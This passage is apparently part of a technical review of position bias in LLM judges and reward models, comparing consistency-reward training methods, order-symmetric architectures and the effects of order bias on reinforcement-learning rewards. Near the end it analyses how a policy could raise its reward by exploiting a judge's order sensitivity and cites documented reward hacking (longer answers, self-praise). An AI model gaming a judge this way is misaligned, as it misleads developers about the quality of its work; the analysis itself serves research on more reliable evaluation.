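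They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three ways and tested it on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs from mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. The figures are percentages of pairs, and the last column shows how often the verdict flipped.

| Training | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped | Right in both orders | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
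| None (starting model) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| One random order per pair | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both orders, ordinary reward | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, both-orders reward | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Training on both orders with the ordinary reward gave the same flip rate as training on one random order. The both-orders reward lowered the flip rate by 8.1 points, or about 1,000 pairs, far too large a drop to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs. The training prompt already included an instruction to avoid position bias, which was not enough on its own.

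On JudgeBench, the both-orders reward lowered the flip rate from 27.7% to 26.0%. That is six of 350 pairs, too few to count as evidence.

Training with the reward took no more compute than training on both orders with the ordinary reward, because each pair needs ten judgments either way, five sampled for each order. However, Whitehouse and colleagues' main results for the 8-billion-parameter judge match the version with the ordinary reward. They chose their models by accuracy on RewardBench in a single random order, which doesn't measure agreement between orders. Their 70-billion-parameter judge, also trained on both orders with the ordinary reward, still flipped on 21.9% of the PPE Correctness pairs.

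*MJ1* (2026) adapts the reward for a judge that handles images as well as text. It copies each judgment, swaps the two responses in the input and the references to them in the reasoning, and uses the copy for the consistency reward instead of generating a new judgment in the second order. If the reasoning is otherwise unchanged, this can detect a preference for one position in the final verdict, but not one that shaped the reasoning.

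*MJ1* skips pairs on which every original judgment was wrong, so that the judge can't earn rewards for correct formatting alone. This could discard the pairs that most need correction, because a judge that always picks the first slot gets every original judgment wrong when the better response is in the second.

### Comparing the two orders within one group

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary reward for a correct verdict but changes the group of judgments that each reward is compared with. The judge writes 16 judgments in each order. The method compares each judgment's reward with the average for its own order and with the average for all 32, then adds the two normalised differences.

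A judge that always picks the first slot gets all 16 verdicts right in one order and all 16 wrong in the other. The judge learns nothing from ordinary GRPO, because within each order every reward equals the average. When the two orders are combined into one group, the average reward for correctness is 0.5, so the right verdicts score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the first slot more likely in one order and less likely in the other.

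Xu, Zhou and colleagues built their labels from questions with known answers. They sampled 20 answers per question from three models and paired correct answers with incorrect ones, which gave about 10,000 pairs. All the judges in the table started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing open judge. They also assembled ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs from difficult reasoning questions.

| Training | Relative training time | JudgeBench, right in both | JudgeBench, consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistency |
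|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| Balanced labels, one order per pair | 1 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| Both orders as separate examples | 2 | 51.7 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| Combined group, overall average only | 1 | 49.1 | 69.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 |
| Combined group, both averages | 1 | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

The combined group did best on every measure and took half as long as training on the two orders separately. It used 32 judgments per pair, the same as ordinary GRPO with one order and a group of 32. But comparing against only the overall average barely changed the judge, so putting both orders in one group isn't enough.

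Consistency also varied with group size. On ReasoningJudgeBench, it was 74.9% with a group of 16, 72.5% with 24, 80.5% with 32 and 80.0% with 64. With a group of 16, the method was no better than ordinary GRPO with balanced labels and a group of 32. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the comparison between orders needs enough samples. The jump between 24 and 32 could also reflect differences between training runs, and repeating each run with a new random seed would show which explanation is right.

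### Labels from the judge's own votes

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a different kind of consistency, agreement among a judge's repeated judgments of a pair. The judge writes eight judgments of the pair in one order, each with a vote for the winner. The method averages these votes, adds the average of the labels it gave the pair earlier in training, and uses the sign of the total as the new label. A judgment earns +1 if it matches this label and −1 if it doesn't, and there is no reward if the total is zero. A matching judgment earns another 0.1 if its written critique is among those most similar to the others.

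This procedure never compares the two orders, and the votes could even reinforce a slot preference. In the running example with B first, the judge picks B with probability 0.731, so B gets at least five of the eight votes about 86% of the time. The label would then usually be B, although the judge favours A on content. With A first, the label would nearly always be A.

In practice, the labels' agreement with human labels rose from 80.3% at the start of training to 91.5% after 320 steps, so a slot preference can't have determined most of them. Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human labels, but they used human labels to select the training data, removing every pair on which all eight judgments agreed with the human verdict.

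The table compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before training, after ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning on human labels, and after *ConsistRM*. Liang and colleagues use the mean in the fourth column to measure robustness to position.

| Training | RewardBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, right in both orders | Mean | RewardBench, accuracy in one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.7 | 50.0 | 59.9 | 78.6 |
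| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 51.1 | 61.3 | 80.0 |
| *ConsistRM* | 74.2 | 56.1 | 65.2 | 80.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the mean by 1.4 points and *ConsistRM* raised it by 5.3. Liang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to more suitable training labels. But without the bonus for similar critiques, the judge scored 52.0% on JudgeBench, about three pairs more than after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain on that benchmark came with the bonus, which might work by making the judge's reasoning less variable. *ConsistRM*'s advantage was also smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.4% on JudgeBench after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.9% after *ConsistRM*, a difference of about five pairs.

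*ConsistRM* needs only eight judgments per pair, none of them in the swapped order. The only other thing it needs is a separate model to measure how similar the critiques are.

### Does accuracy rise with agreement?

All three reinforcement learning studies report the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. This share can rise because the judge is more accurate or because its verdict changes less often when the order is swapped. It equals the mean accuracy of the two orders minus half the share of pairs judged correctly in only one, so the table splits each gain into these two parts, in percentage points. The table compares *J1* with training on both orders with the ordinary reward, *J4R* with balanced labels at the same training time, and *ConsistRM* with ordinary fine-tuning. The *ConsistRM* row assumes that the published accuracy in one order is close to the mean of both.

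| Method and benchmark | Gain in pairs right in both orders | From higher mean accuracy | From fewer pairs right in only one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J1*, PPE Correctness | 4.8 | −0.5 | 5.3 |
| *J1*, JudgeBench | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| *J4R*, JudgeBench | 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| *J4R*, ReasoningJudgeBench | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| *ConsistRM*, RewardBench | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Most of each gain came from better agreement between the two orders. The accuracy gains were small, with none on PPE Correctness, the largest benchmark. *J4R* looks better compared with the judge trained on both orders separately, gaining 3.4 points of accuracy on JudgeBench and 1.8 on ReasoningJudgeBench, because that judge's mean accuracy was lower.

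On PPE Correctness, the share of pairs that the *J1* judge got right in exactly one order fell by 10.6 points. The share right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, but the share right in neither rose by 5.8, from 21.5% to 27.3%. When the judge stopped relying on position, its preference on these pairs seems to have been right only about half the time. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to reduce order sensitivity in language models generally, reports how often a model is consistently wrong as well as how often it is consistent, to guard against mistaking consistency for accuracy.

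Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores each response separately. It was right on 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs and gave both responses the same score on 9.4%. They conclude that it outperforms the judge that reads both responses together, which was right in both orders on 43.9% at best. If ties earn half credit, however, the judge that scores separately reaches 58.5%, almost the same as the 58.3% mean accuracy of the judge that reads both.

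## Which architectures give the same verdict in either order by design?

Swap augmentation and consistency training lower the order part of a model's log-odds, but none of the judges they produced was fully consistent. An architecture makes the order part zero for every input, whatever its weights, if its formula for the log-odds changes sign when the responses are swapped. Several designs do this, and they differ in how many times the network has to run and whether it can use one response as context when it reads the other.

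### Scoring each response alone

A scalar reward model is antisymmetric because its log-odds, r(A) − r(B), change sign when the responses trade places. The network scores each response separately. If two solutions to a maths problem disagree at one step, a joint model that reads both can check that step, but a scalar model has to find the mistake without the other solution to compare against.

The evidence on how much joint reading helps is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 judged Lean proofs more accurately when it read both together, but in the *J1* experiment joint and separate reading scored the same once ties earned half credit.

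Sun and colleagues ask whether training requires the subtraction. Their criterion is "order consistency", which means that a model ranks responses as the annotators do and is unrelated to slot order. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss aims for this by predicting each comparison's result from a score difference. Their alternative is a classifier that reads one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The two predictions for a pair need not be opposite, so the classifier can predict that both responses won. Sun and colleagues call this relaxing the antisymmetry constraint, and argue that a classifier that predicts well will satisfy the constraint anyway.

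The verdict stays the same in either order despite this change, because the classifier still scores each response separately. Suppose it gives A a 90% chance of winning and B an 80% chance. The log-odds are 2.20 and 1.39, so A leads by 0.81 whether it comes first or second. However, that lead no longer corresponds to a probability that A beats B, because the classifier estimates how often a response beats the opponents it typically meets. A mediocre response that usually met poor opponents will score well.

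Sun and colleagues also prove that if the annotators are accurate, a model that closely matches their labels must largely match the true ranking. Their bound is loose. If the model matches 99.5% of the labels and the annotators are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair, the bound, with one choice of its constants, guarantees that the model orders 70% of pairs correctly. Adding the two error rates, 0.5% and 2.6%, gives an error of at most 3.1%, which guarantees 96.9%.

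### Two runs and a subtraction

A network f that reads both responses in one input can also be part of an antisymmetric model. The developer runs it in both orders and defines the log-odds as

g(A,B) = f(A,B) − f(B,A)

Exchanging the responses gives f(B,A) − f(A,B), which is −g(A,B), so the model is antisymmetric however biased f is.

This two-pass head can represent every antisymmetric function. Take any g with g(B,A) = −g(A,B) and let f be half of it. Then

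f(A,B) − f(B,A) = g(A,B)/2 − g(B,A)/2 = g(A,B)/2 + g(A,B)/2 = g(A,B)

Subtracting f(B, A) from f(A, B) excludes only functions that violate antisymmetry, so the head can still represent cyclic preferences. If f ignores its second input and returns r(A), the head becomes a scalar reward model. The head must run f twice per pair.

Comparator networks for ranking had this kind of symmetry built in before language models served as judges. SortNet is a small network that reads two items at once, with one output for "better" and one for "worse". It shares weights so that swapping the items swaps the outputs. DirectRanker subtracts one item's feature vector from the other's, takes a weighted sum of the differences and applies a function that changes sign with its input. That sum equals the difference between the two items' own weighted sums, so DirectRanker ranks items by a scalar score and can't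 represent cycles.

The two-pass formula is the log-odds average from the section on averaging, apart from a factor of 2. What changes is the training. A developer who averages afterwards has trained the model on each order separately, with a loss for each. A developer who trains the head end to end applies one loss to the difference. If A is the better response, and f is scaled so that g equals the content part c, the convexity of log loss gives

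ln(1 + e^(−c)) ≤ ½ [ln(1 + e^(−(c + o))) + ln(1 + e^(−(c − o)))]

The left side is the end-to-end loss and the right side is the ordinary loss over both orders. In the running example, with c = 1 and o = 2, they are 0.313 and 0.681. Ordinary training penalizes the model for an order part that averaging will later cancel, while the end-to-end loss sends no gradient to the order part.

A single run of an end-to-end head is meaningless because any amount that f adds in both orders cancels when the outputs are subtracted. Outputs of 40 and 39 give the same verdict as outputs of 1 and 0. A developer who trains on each order separately can still run easy pairs once and save the second run for close ones. End-to-end training might make up for losing that option by producing a better content part, since it optimises the number that the developer will use. Training one base model both ways on the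 same pairs would test this.

### A vector for each response

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* keeps the low cost of separate scoring but replaces the scalar with a vector. Its General Preference Model turns each response into a vector v, after reading the prompt and that response alone. In two dimensions, with v(A) = (a₁, a₂) and v(B) = (b₁, b₂), the log-odds are

s(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Exchanging the letters gives b₁a₂ − b₂a₁, the same number with the opposite sign. For longer vectors, the model applies this formula to each successive pair of coordinates and adds the results. In matrix form, s(A,B) is the inner product of Rv(A) and v(B), where R is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −R. Moving R from one side of an inner product to the other transposes it, so

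s(B,A) = ⟨Rv(B), v(A)⟩ = ⟨v(B), Rᵀv(A)⟩ = −⟨v(B), Rv(A)⟩ = −s(A,B)

The model scales each vector to length 1, so in two dimensions s(A,B) is the sine of the counterclockwise angle from A's vector to B's. If the angle is 120 degrees, s(A,B) is 0.866 and s(B,A) is −0.866. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unscaled, the logistic function turns them into probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30.

With a third response C another 120 degrees on, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. A model that gives each response a single scalar score cannot produce this cycle.

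A sine never exceeds 1, so unscaled planar vectors can't give a probability above 0.731. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 would turn a probability of 0.70 into more than 0.999. The General Preference Model also has a small network that computes a weight for each pair of coordinates from the prompt. The weights don't depend on the responses, so they preserve antisymmetry.

If every vector is (r, 1) and is not scaled to length 1, the formula reduces to r(A) − r(B), the Bradley-Terry model. Like a scalar model, the General Preference Model runs once per response, and comparing a pair then takes only a few multiplications. But the network computes each vector without seeing the rival response, so the vector must contain all the information needed for a comparison with any rival. The proof that vectors can reproduce any antisymmetric table of preferences among k responses lets the vectors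 have 2k coordinates, whereas those in the trained models had between two and eight.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models trained on about 80,000 pairs, in percent.

| Base model | Scalar | 2 coordinates | 4 coordinates | 6 coordinates | 8 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 | 81.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.86 | 91.90 |

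Vector models were more accurate than the scalar model at every size, by a wide margin on the smaller base model. With Llama and eight coordinates, the gain came from the chat categories, and the vector model was slightly less accurate than the scalar model on safety and reasoning.

The ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain these gains. Scalar scores can reproduce any verdicts on pairs that share no responses, and RewardBench consists largely of such pairs. The gains may come from the prompt-dependent weights, or vectors may be easier to train. The comparison also includes no joint model, which would take both responses as input together, so it doesn't show what is lost by embedding them separately.

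A second experiment tested cycles directly, on four datasets built from multi-aspect ratings so that preferences run in a circle. The vector model scored 100% on all four, and the scalar model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so it can score at most 66.7% if the three appear equally often. Three of the four results are close to that limit, although the paper describes the scalar model as behaving like a random guess. The test pairs were different from the training pairs but came from the same dataset, so the 100% doesn't show that the vector model would recognise cycles on new prompts.

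*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vector formula can't always represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. In a plane, it never can. A response there beats those whose vectors lie less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from its own, so the whole cycle would have to lie within that half circle. But within a half circle, each response beats those further round and loses to those behind it, so they form a ranking and can't form a cycle. The paper proves that vectors with four or more coordinates can represent some cycles together with a clear winner, but that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle for which they can't.

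Their remedy adds the two formulas:

s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + ⟨Rv(A), v(B)⟩

A sum of antisymmetric terms is antisymmetric. Architectures that use this fact take the idea from a theorem in game theory, which splits any antisymmetric score into a ranking and a remainder. Each response's rank score is its average log-odds against all the responses, itself included. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C. The rank scores are then 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, which predict log-odds of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Subtracting these predictions leaves remainders of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A, which form a pure cycle.

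With unit vectors and no extra weights, the cyclic term can't exceed 1, so a response beats all the others if its scalar score is more than 1 higher than each of theirs. Huang and colleagues clip the scalar scores to a fixed range and weight the two terms, so in their trained model a higher scalar score can guarantee a win only if the range is wide enough. They report gains over both the scalar and the vector model on RewardBench 2, including a 1.23% gain with Gemma-2B-it.

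### One pass without a first slot

The remaining approach puts all the responses into one input and changes the transformer so that no response comes first. Egressy and Stühmer found that removing both the causal mask and the position encodings makes a model ignore the order of the responses, but also the order of the words within them. Their full design, Set-LLM, restores the word order within each response in two steps.

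Each option's tokens start from the same position number, so if the question ends at position 5, every option starts at position 6. An attention mask stops the tokens of one option from attending to those of another, so the model can tell which words belong together. Without the mask, the repeated position numbers may not be enough to distinguish an input whose options call Paris great and London awful from one with the adjectives swapped.

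Attention updates each token using its own content and position number and those of the tokens it may read. Swapping the two options doesn't change any token's content, its position number or which tokens it may read, so its update in the first layer is the same in both orders. The same argument then applies to each later layer. Every token therefore ends with the same representation in both orders, including the last token of the prompt, from which the model writes its answer.

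That last step creates a problem for a preference model. Let p(A,B) be the probability the model assigns to the word "first" at the last token when A is shown before B. Because the representation is the same in both orders, p(A,B) = p(B,A). Antisymmetry also requires p(A,B) = 1 − p(B,A), so p = 0.5 for every pair. An order-invariant model does not represent which response came first, so its answer to "first or second?" carries no information.

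A multiple-choice model can avoid the question by naming the answer itself, such as "Paris". Egressy and Stühmer removed the option numbers from one benchmark's prompts because numbering would have brought an order back in. Two long responses have no such short names. The model can instead take a score from a token that belongs to each response, so that the score moves with the response, and compare the scores:

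l(A,B) = s(A) − s(B)

Two later designs have this form. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) keeps causal processing within the shared prompt and within each candidate, blocks attention between candidates, and restarts the position numbers at each candidate. A shared scoring layer then gives each candidate a score. *DeciForm* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) encodes each candidate in its own branch after the shared text and scores it against a query vector computed without the candidates. The recommender of Bito and colleagues, described in the section on causes, isolates its candidates in much the same way.

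In all three designs, a candidate's score depends only on the shared text and on that candidate, so each design acts as a scalar reward model on a pair of responses. It reads a long prompt once for both responses instead of twice, but it can't check one response against the other or represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Amit notes that his experiments use ordinary dense attention code, so they don't show any saving in computation.

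Set-LLM is less strict. Its mask blocks direct attention between options but lets the question and every option attend to each other. Information about option B can therefore reach option A in two steps, through the words of the question. A's score, s(A | A,B), then depends on B, but the difference s(A | A,B) − s(B | A,B) is still antisymmetric. The model reads the options jointly in a single pass, although A receives only a summary of B, held in the shared text. Tian and colleagues deliberately block this route when they use ModernBERT, which has no causal mask, by preventing the shared text from attending to the candidates at any layer.

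Egressy and Stühmer also tried letting options attend to each other directly, with repeated position numbers but without the mask between options. This version was just as symmetric, but it scored 81.2% on the two-option benchmark PIQA, against 84.3% with the mask. Part of the gap may come from the model confusing words from different options. A symmetric model could in principle distinguish tokens in the same option from tokens in the other without using the options' order, and so attend to both directly.

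### Rounding errors and sorting

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding 1.00 then gives 1.01. Swapping the responses changes the order in which attention adds the same terms, and the differences build up over the layers.

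Egressy and Stühmer trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, but evaluated in 32-bit precision. They saw no inconsistencies there, though the runs were slower. Reordering the candidates still changed the choice of Amit's isolated models on 0.1% to 1.2% of test examples. Rounding is the likely cause, since his backbones computed in bfloat16 during training, but he doesn't test this. In a separate version trained on 250,000 examples, reordering moved one example's probability by almost 0.08. A scalar reward model and a two-pass head avoid the problem because a swap leaves each of their inputs unchanged and only reverses the final subtraction.

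Tian and colleagues make the computation identical for either order instead of making it more precise. Before each run, they sort the candidates by the bytes of their text, and afterwards they put the scores back in the displayed order. They break ties using the candidates' content. Their model's verdict did not change with order in any test.

Sorting the two responses by their text would make any deterministic model give the same verdict in either order, even an ordinary joint model with a strong slot bias, as Tian and colleagues point out. It is therefore the easiest way to combine exact symmetry, joint reading and a single pass. But it hides the bias without removing it. In the running example, the model picks A with log-odds of 3 if A's text sorts first, and B with log-odds of 1 if B's text sorts first, whichever order the pair arrives in. The verdict then depends on the opening characters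 of the responses, yet a swap test would show perfect consistency. An evaluator has to switch off the sorting to see the order part of the log-odds.

The table compares the designs. The column for 16 responses counts the runs needed to compare every pair.

| Design | Runs for one pair | Runs for 16 responses | Reads one response in the light of the other | Can represent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
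| Scalar difference | 2 | 16 | no | no |
| Skew-symmetric vectors | 2 | 16 | no | yes |
| Two-pass head | 2 | 240 | yes | yes |
| One pass, isolated responses | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Set-LLM mask, one score per response | 1 | 120 | through the shared text | yes |
| Sorted input to a joint model | 1 | 120 | yes | yes |

A single run over 16 isolated responses processes all their text, so it takes much more compute than one run of a scalar model.

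### Accuracy against order-dependent models

Set-LLM has the most favourable results. The table shows percent accuracy on PIQA for models that had the same extra training on about 10,000 instruction-following examples before fine-tuning. The third column counts only questions that the ordinary model answers correctly in both orders.

| Base model | Ordinary, average of both orders | Ordinary, right in both orders | Ordinary, vote over both orders | Set-LLM, one run |
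|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 83.98 | 77.31 | 84.17 | 85.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.57 | 71.33 | 79.49 | 81.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.92 | 81.72 | 86.83 | 88.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.81 | 86.29 | 90.75 | 91.62 |

Set-LLM gained 0.8 to 2.1 points over an ordinary model's average. Across five base models and four benchmarks, it beat that average in 18 of 20 comparisons and a vote over the different orders in 16 of 20. The vote is a weak baseline on PIQA because, with two options, it settles every disagreement between the orders at random, so on average it can't improve on a single run. Averaging the probabilities could have improved on a single run.

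On PIQA with Gemma 2B, Set-LLM scored 84.33% without the extra training, almost the same as the ordinary model's 84.11%. The extra training raised Set-LLM's score by 1.5 points but did not improve the ordinary model's. A pretrained model probably needs some training with an attention pattern it has never used. Egressy and Stühmer also fine-tuned on each benchmark and tested on the other three, where Set-LLM did best in 10 of 12 cases. The benchmarks are multiple-choice questions with short options, so the results may be weak evidence of how well Set-LLM compares two long responses.

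Isolating the candidates clearly lowered ranking quality in recommendation. The table compares Bito and colleagues' model, which isolates the candidates, with the same language model after ordinary fine-tuning. It reports nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1.

| Language model and dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Isolated candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 0.849 | 0.817 |
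| Mistral 7B, films | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 0.411 | 0.387 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.462 | 0.417 |

The isolated model scored 2% to 10% lower than the ordinary model. Bito and colleagues suggest that blocking attention between candidates may discard useful comparisons. The isolated model's rankings also changed slightly with input order. Agreement between rankings of 25 films was 0.988, which means that about two of the 300 pairs of films changed places.

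Amit's models choose one action or answer from a list. For each of three language models, he trained an ordinary and an isolated version on the same data and tested both on examples similar to the training data and on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. All figures are percentages.

| Language model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, isolated | OOD accuracy, ordinary | OOD accuracy, isolated | Flips, ordinary | Flips, isolated |
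|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.38 | 84.66 | 80.44 | 80.71 | 8.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.84 | 84.96 | 75.09 | 74.37 | 18.16 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.05 | 92.22 | 83.43 | 83.83 | 7.19 | 0.67 |

Isolation did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test set and reduced it little or not at all on the OOD examples. But it worsened the OOD log loss in all three cases, for example from 0.640 to 0.723 with Gemma, so the isolated models' probabilities were less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary models also did better on some questions with two candidates. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

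Amit's ablation with Gemma, like that of Bito and colleagues, found that blocking attention between candidates matters more than restarting the position numbers. Blocking attention lowered the flip rate from 8.30% to 3.82%, while restarting the position numbers without blocking attention raised it to 12.16%. Training in random orders was unnecessary for symmetry, since the isolated model flipped on 0.04% of examples without it.

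Tian and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because their sorted joint model is as stable under reordering as their isolated one. They tested 5,000 questions with several candidates and 5,000 with two possible answers.

| Language model and encoding | Accuracy, several candidates | Accuracy, two answers | Flips, several candidates | Flips, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, joint | 76.50 | 88.32 | 13.38 | 4.08 |
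| Qwen3.5-9B, joint and sorted | 76.72 | 88.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, isolated | 77.38 | 88.92 | 0 | 0 |
| ModernBERT-large, joint | 75.08 | 85.44 | 12.36 | 9.48 |
| ModernBERT-large, joint and sorted | 75.34 | 85.68 | 0 | 0 |
| ModernBERT-large, isolated | 76.18 | 86.42 | 0 | 0 |

The isolated model outscored the sorted one in all four comparisons, by 22 to 42 questions out of 5,000. The gains are small and come from single training runs, but joint reading showed no benefit. Isolation was slower, taking 95.8 milliseconds per request with Qwen, against 93.9 for the sorted model, and 21.6 with ModernBERT, against 19.2.

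Reading the candidates together could add little on these tasks, because in questions with several candidates, most are class labels such as news topics, and a model can judge whether a label fits a text without seeing the others. It may help more when a model compares two essays that make different mistakes. For response preferences, the results above come only from models that score or embed each response separately, and their baseline is a scalar reward model that already had no order effect.

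The two-answer questions come from five sources, including HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between responses. Their candidates are the two possible answers, so the architecture guarantees symmetry between "yes" and "no". But if a developer puts two responses into the shared text and asks whether the first is better, the model reads them in sequence like any other transformer, and its verdict can still change when the responses are swapped.

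## What happens when an order-sensitive model picks answers or supplies rewards?

Most joint preference models in use have none of the symmetric designs above. Developers use them mainly to supply rewards in reinforcement learning for the language model being trained (the policy), and to pick the best of several answers to a prompt at the point of use. In both cases, the harm from an order effect depends largely on which answer goes into which slot.

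### A fixed slot flattens the reward

A joint model can only reward an answer by comparing it with another one. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common setup in which the policy writes a reference answer by always choosing its most likely next token, then samples several other answers. The reward for each sampled answer is the probability that the judge prefers it to the reference, with the sampled answer shown as "Response A".

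If the judge's order part o is the same on every pair, this reward still ranks the answers correctly, because σ(c + o) rises with c whatever o is. But it rises more slowly where the logistic curve is flatter. The table shows how the reward changes when the policy's answer improves from level with the reference (c = 0) to ahead of it by 1 in log-odds.

| How the judge reads the pair | Reward at c = 0 | Reward at c = 1 | Gain |
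|---|---|---|---|
| No order part | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| Order part of 2 in favour of the policy's answer | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| Order part of 2 in favour of the reference | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.150 |
| Probability average of both orders | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.111 |

Averaging the log-odds across both orders would restore the full gain of 0.231. If a developer can run only one order, it is better to put the policy's answer in the slot the judge is biased against, because its reward then starts low on the curve and has room to rise.

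The flattening matters less in GRPO, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. For example, three answers with c = 0, 0.5 and 1 have normalised rewards of −1.25, 0.05 and 1.20 without an order part, and −1.30, 0.17 and 1.13 with an order part of 2, so the training signal is almost the same.

Normalisation helps less when the judge returns a sampled verdict, because the order part shrinks the gap between rewards more than it shrinks the randomness of the verdicts. With an order part of 2 in the answer's favour, telling the answer at c = 1 from the answer at c = 0 takes about 3.5 times as many verdicts as it would with no order part, for the same reliability. Splitting the verdicts evenly between the two orders reduces this to 2.2 times as many. A flattened reward also counts for less if the developer adds it to another reward, such as one for correct formatting.

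### A random slot adds noise

Drawing the slot at random for each answer gives the same average reward as running both orders, but individual rewards vary widely. With an order part of 2, an answer as good as the reference gets 0.881 in the first slot and 0.119 in the second. An answer that is better by 1 gets 0.953 in the first slot and 0.269 in the second. The weaker answer gets the higher reward whenever it is in the first slot and the stronger one is in the second, which happens a quarter of the time.

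A developer can avoid this without extra computation by randomly choosing the slot once per prompt and using it for every answer in the group. The comparison among the answers is then fair, and the order effect only shrinks the differences between their rewards.

### An order part that the policy can influence

Both arguments so far assume that the order term o doesn't depend on the answer's content. A policy whose answers always appear in the first slot gets a reward of σ(c + o), so if o does depend on content, the policy can raise its reward by raising either c or o. Suppose a confident opening sentence raises o from 2 to 3 when the answer comes first, but makes the answer worse, so that c falls from 1 to 0.5. The reward rises from 0.953 to 0.971, and training will favour the confident opening.

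The probability average removes this incentive, since the same change lowers the averaged reward from 0.611 to 0.523. It leaves another incentive, though, because a large order part pulls the average towards 0.5 from either side. An answer that is worse than the reference by 1 gets 0.269 from a judge with no order part and 0.389 when the order part is 2. A policy whose answer is weaker than the reference can therefore gain by making the judge more sensitive to order. When the reference is the policy's own most likely answer, many sampled answers will be weaker than it. The log-odds average has neither problem, because the order part o cancels.

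This is a prediction from the arithmetic. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents a more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which policies learn to write longer answers and append praise of their own work.

### Correcting the judge during its training

Jia and colleagues trained Writing-Zero, a creative-writing model, with a generative judge. The judge reads two texts, writes principles and a critique, and gives each text a score from 0 to 10.

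They first fine-tuned the judge on examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. To keep this bias out of the data, they showed Claude 1,000 pairs in both orders and kept only the 500 that it judged correctly both ways. The resulting judge still favoured the second text. It can't have learned this from an imbalance in the verdicts, since the better text came first in exactly half of the examples, and Claude itself favoured the first text. The bias more likely came from the base model or from the output format, in which the judge scores the second text last.

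The lean faded during reinforcement learning on pairs balanced between the two orders, and the share of verdicts for the first slot moved gradually towards 50%. That share still varied from batch to batch, so Jia and colleagues added a position weight. It multiplies the advantage of each correct judgment, meaning the amount by which training reinforces it, by

(number of verdicts in the batch for the other slot) / (half the batch size)

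If the judge picks the first slot on 60% of a batch, correct verdicts for the first slot get a weight of 0.8 and those for the second get 1.2, so training reinforces the less frequently picked slot more strongly. Jia and colleagues report that this weighting visibly reduced the variance between batches.

Some of that variance comes from chance rather than bias. In batches of 64 randomly ordered pairs, even a judge that is always right will have a share of first-slot picks that varies with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, because the better text comes first more often in some batches. The weight then reduces the credit for correct verdicts. Putting both orders of every pair in the same batch would remove this source of variation.

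A share of 50% also doesn't show that the judge picks the same text in either order, since opposite slot preferences on different texts cancel out and leave no overall preference for the weight to correct. Jia and colleagues' judge was right on only 57.5% and 54.8% of the pairs in two internal writing tests, so many pairs could be discordant.

### How a slot preference would reach the policy

To train the policy, Jia and colleagues sample a group of answers, pick one at random as the reference and compare the others with it. An answer gets +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise. They use this number as the advantage without subtracting the group average, on the grounds that its expected value is zero.

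That holds for a single verdict without a slot preference. If every answer took the same slot and the judge picked that slot 60% of the time when the answers were equally good, the average reward would be +0.2. A constant offset like this cancels over many samples, but it makes each update noisier unless it is subtracted, as it would be in GRPO.

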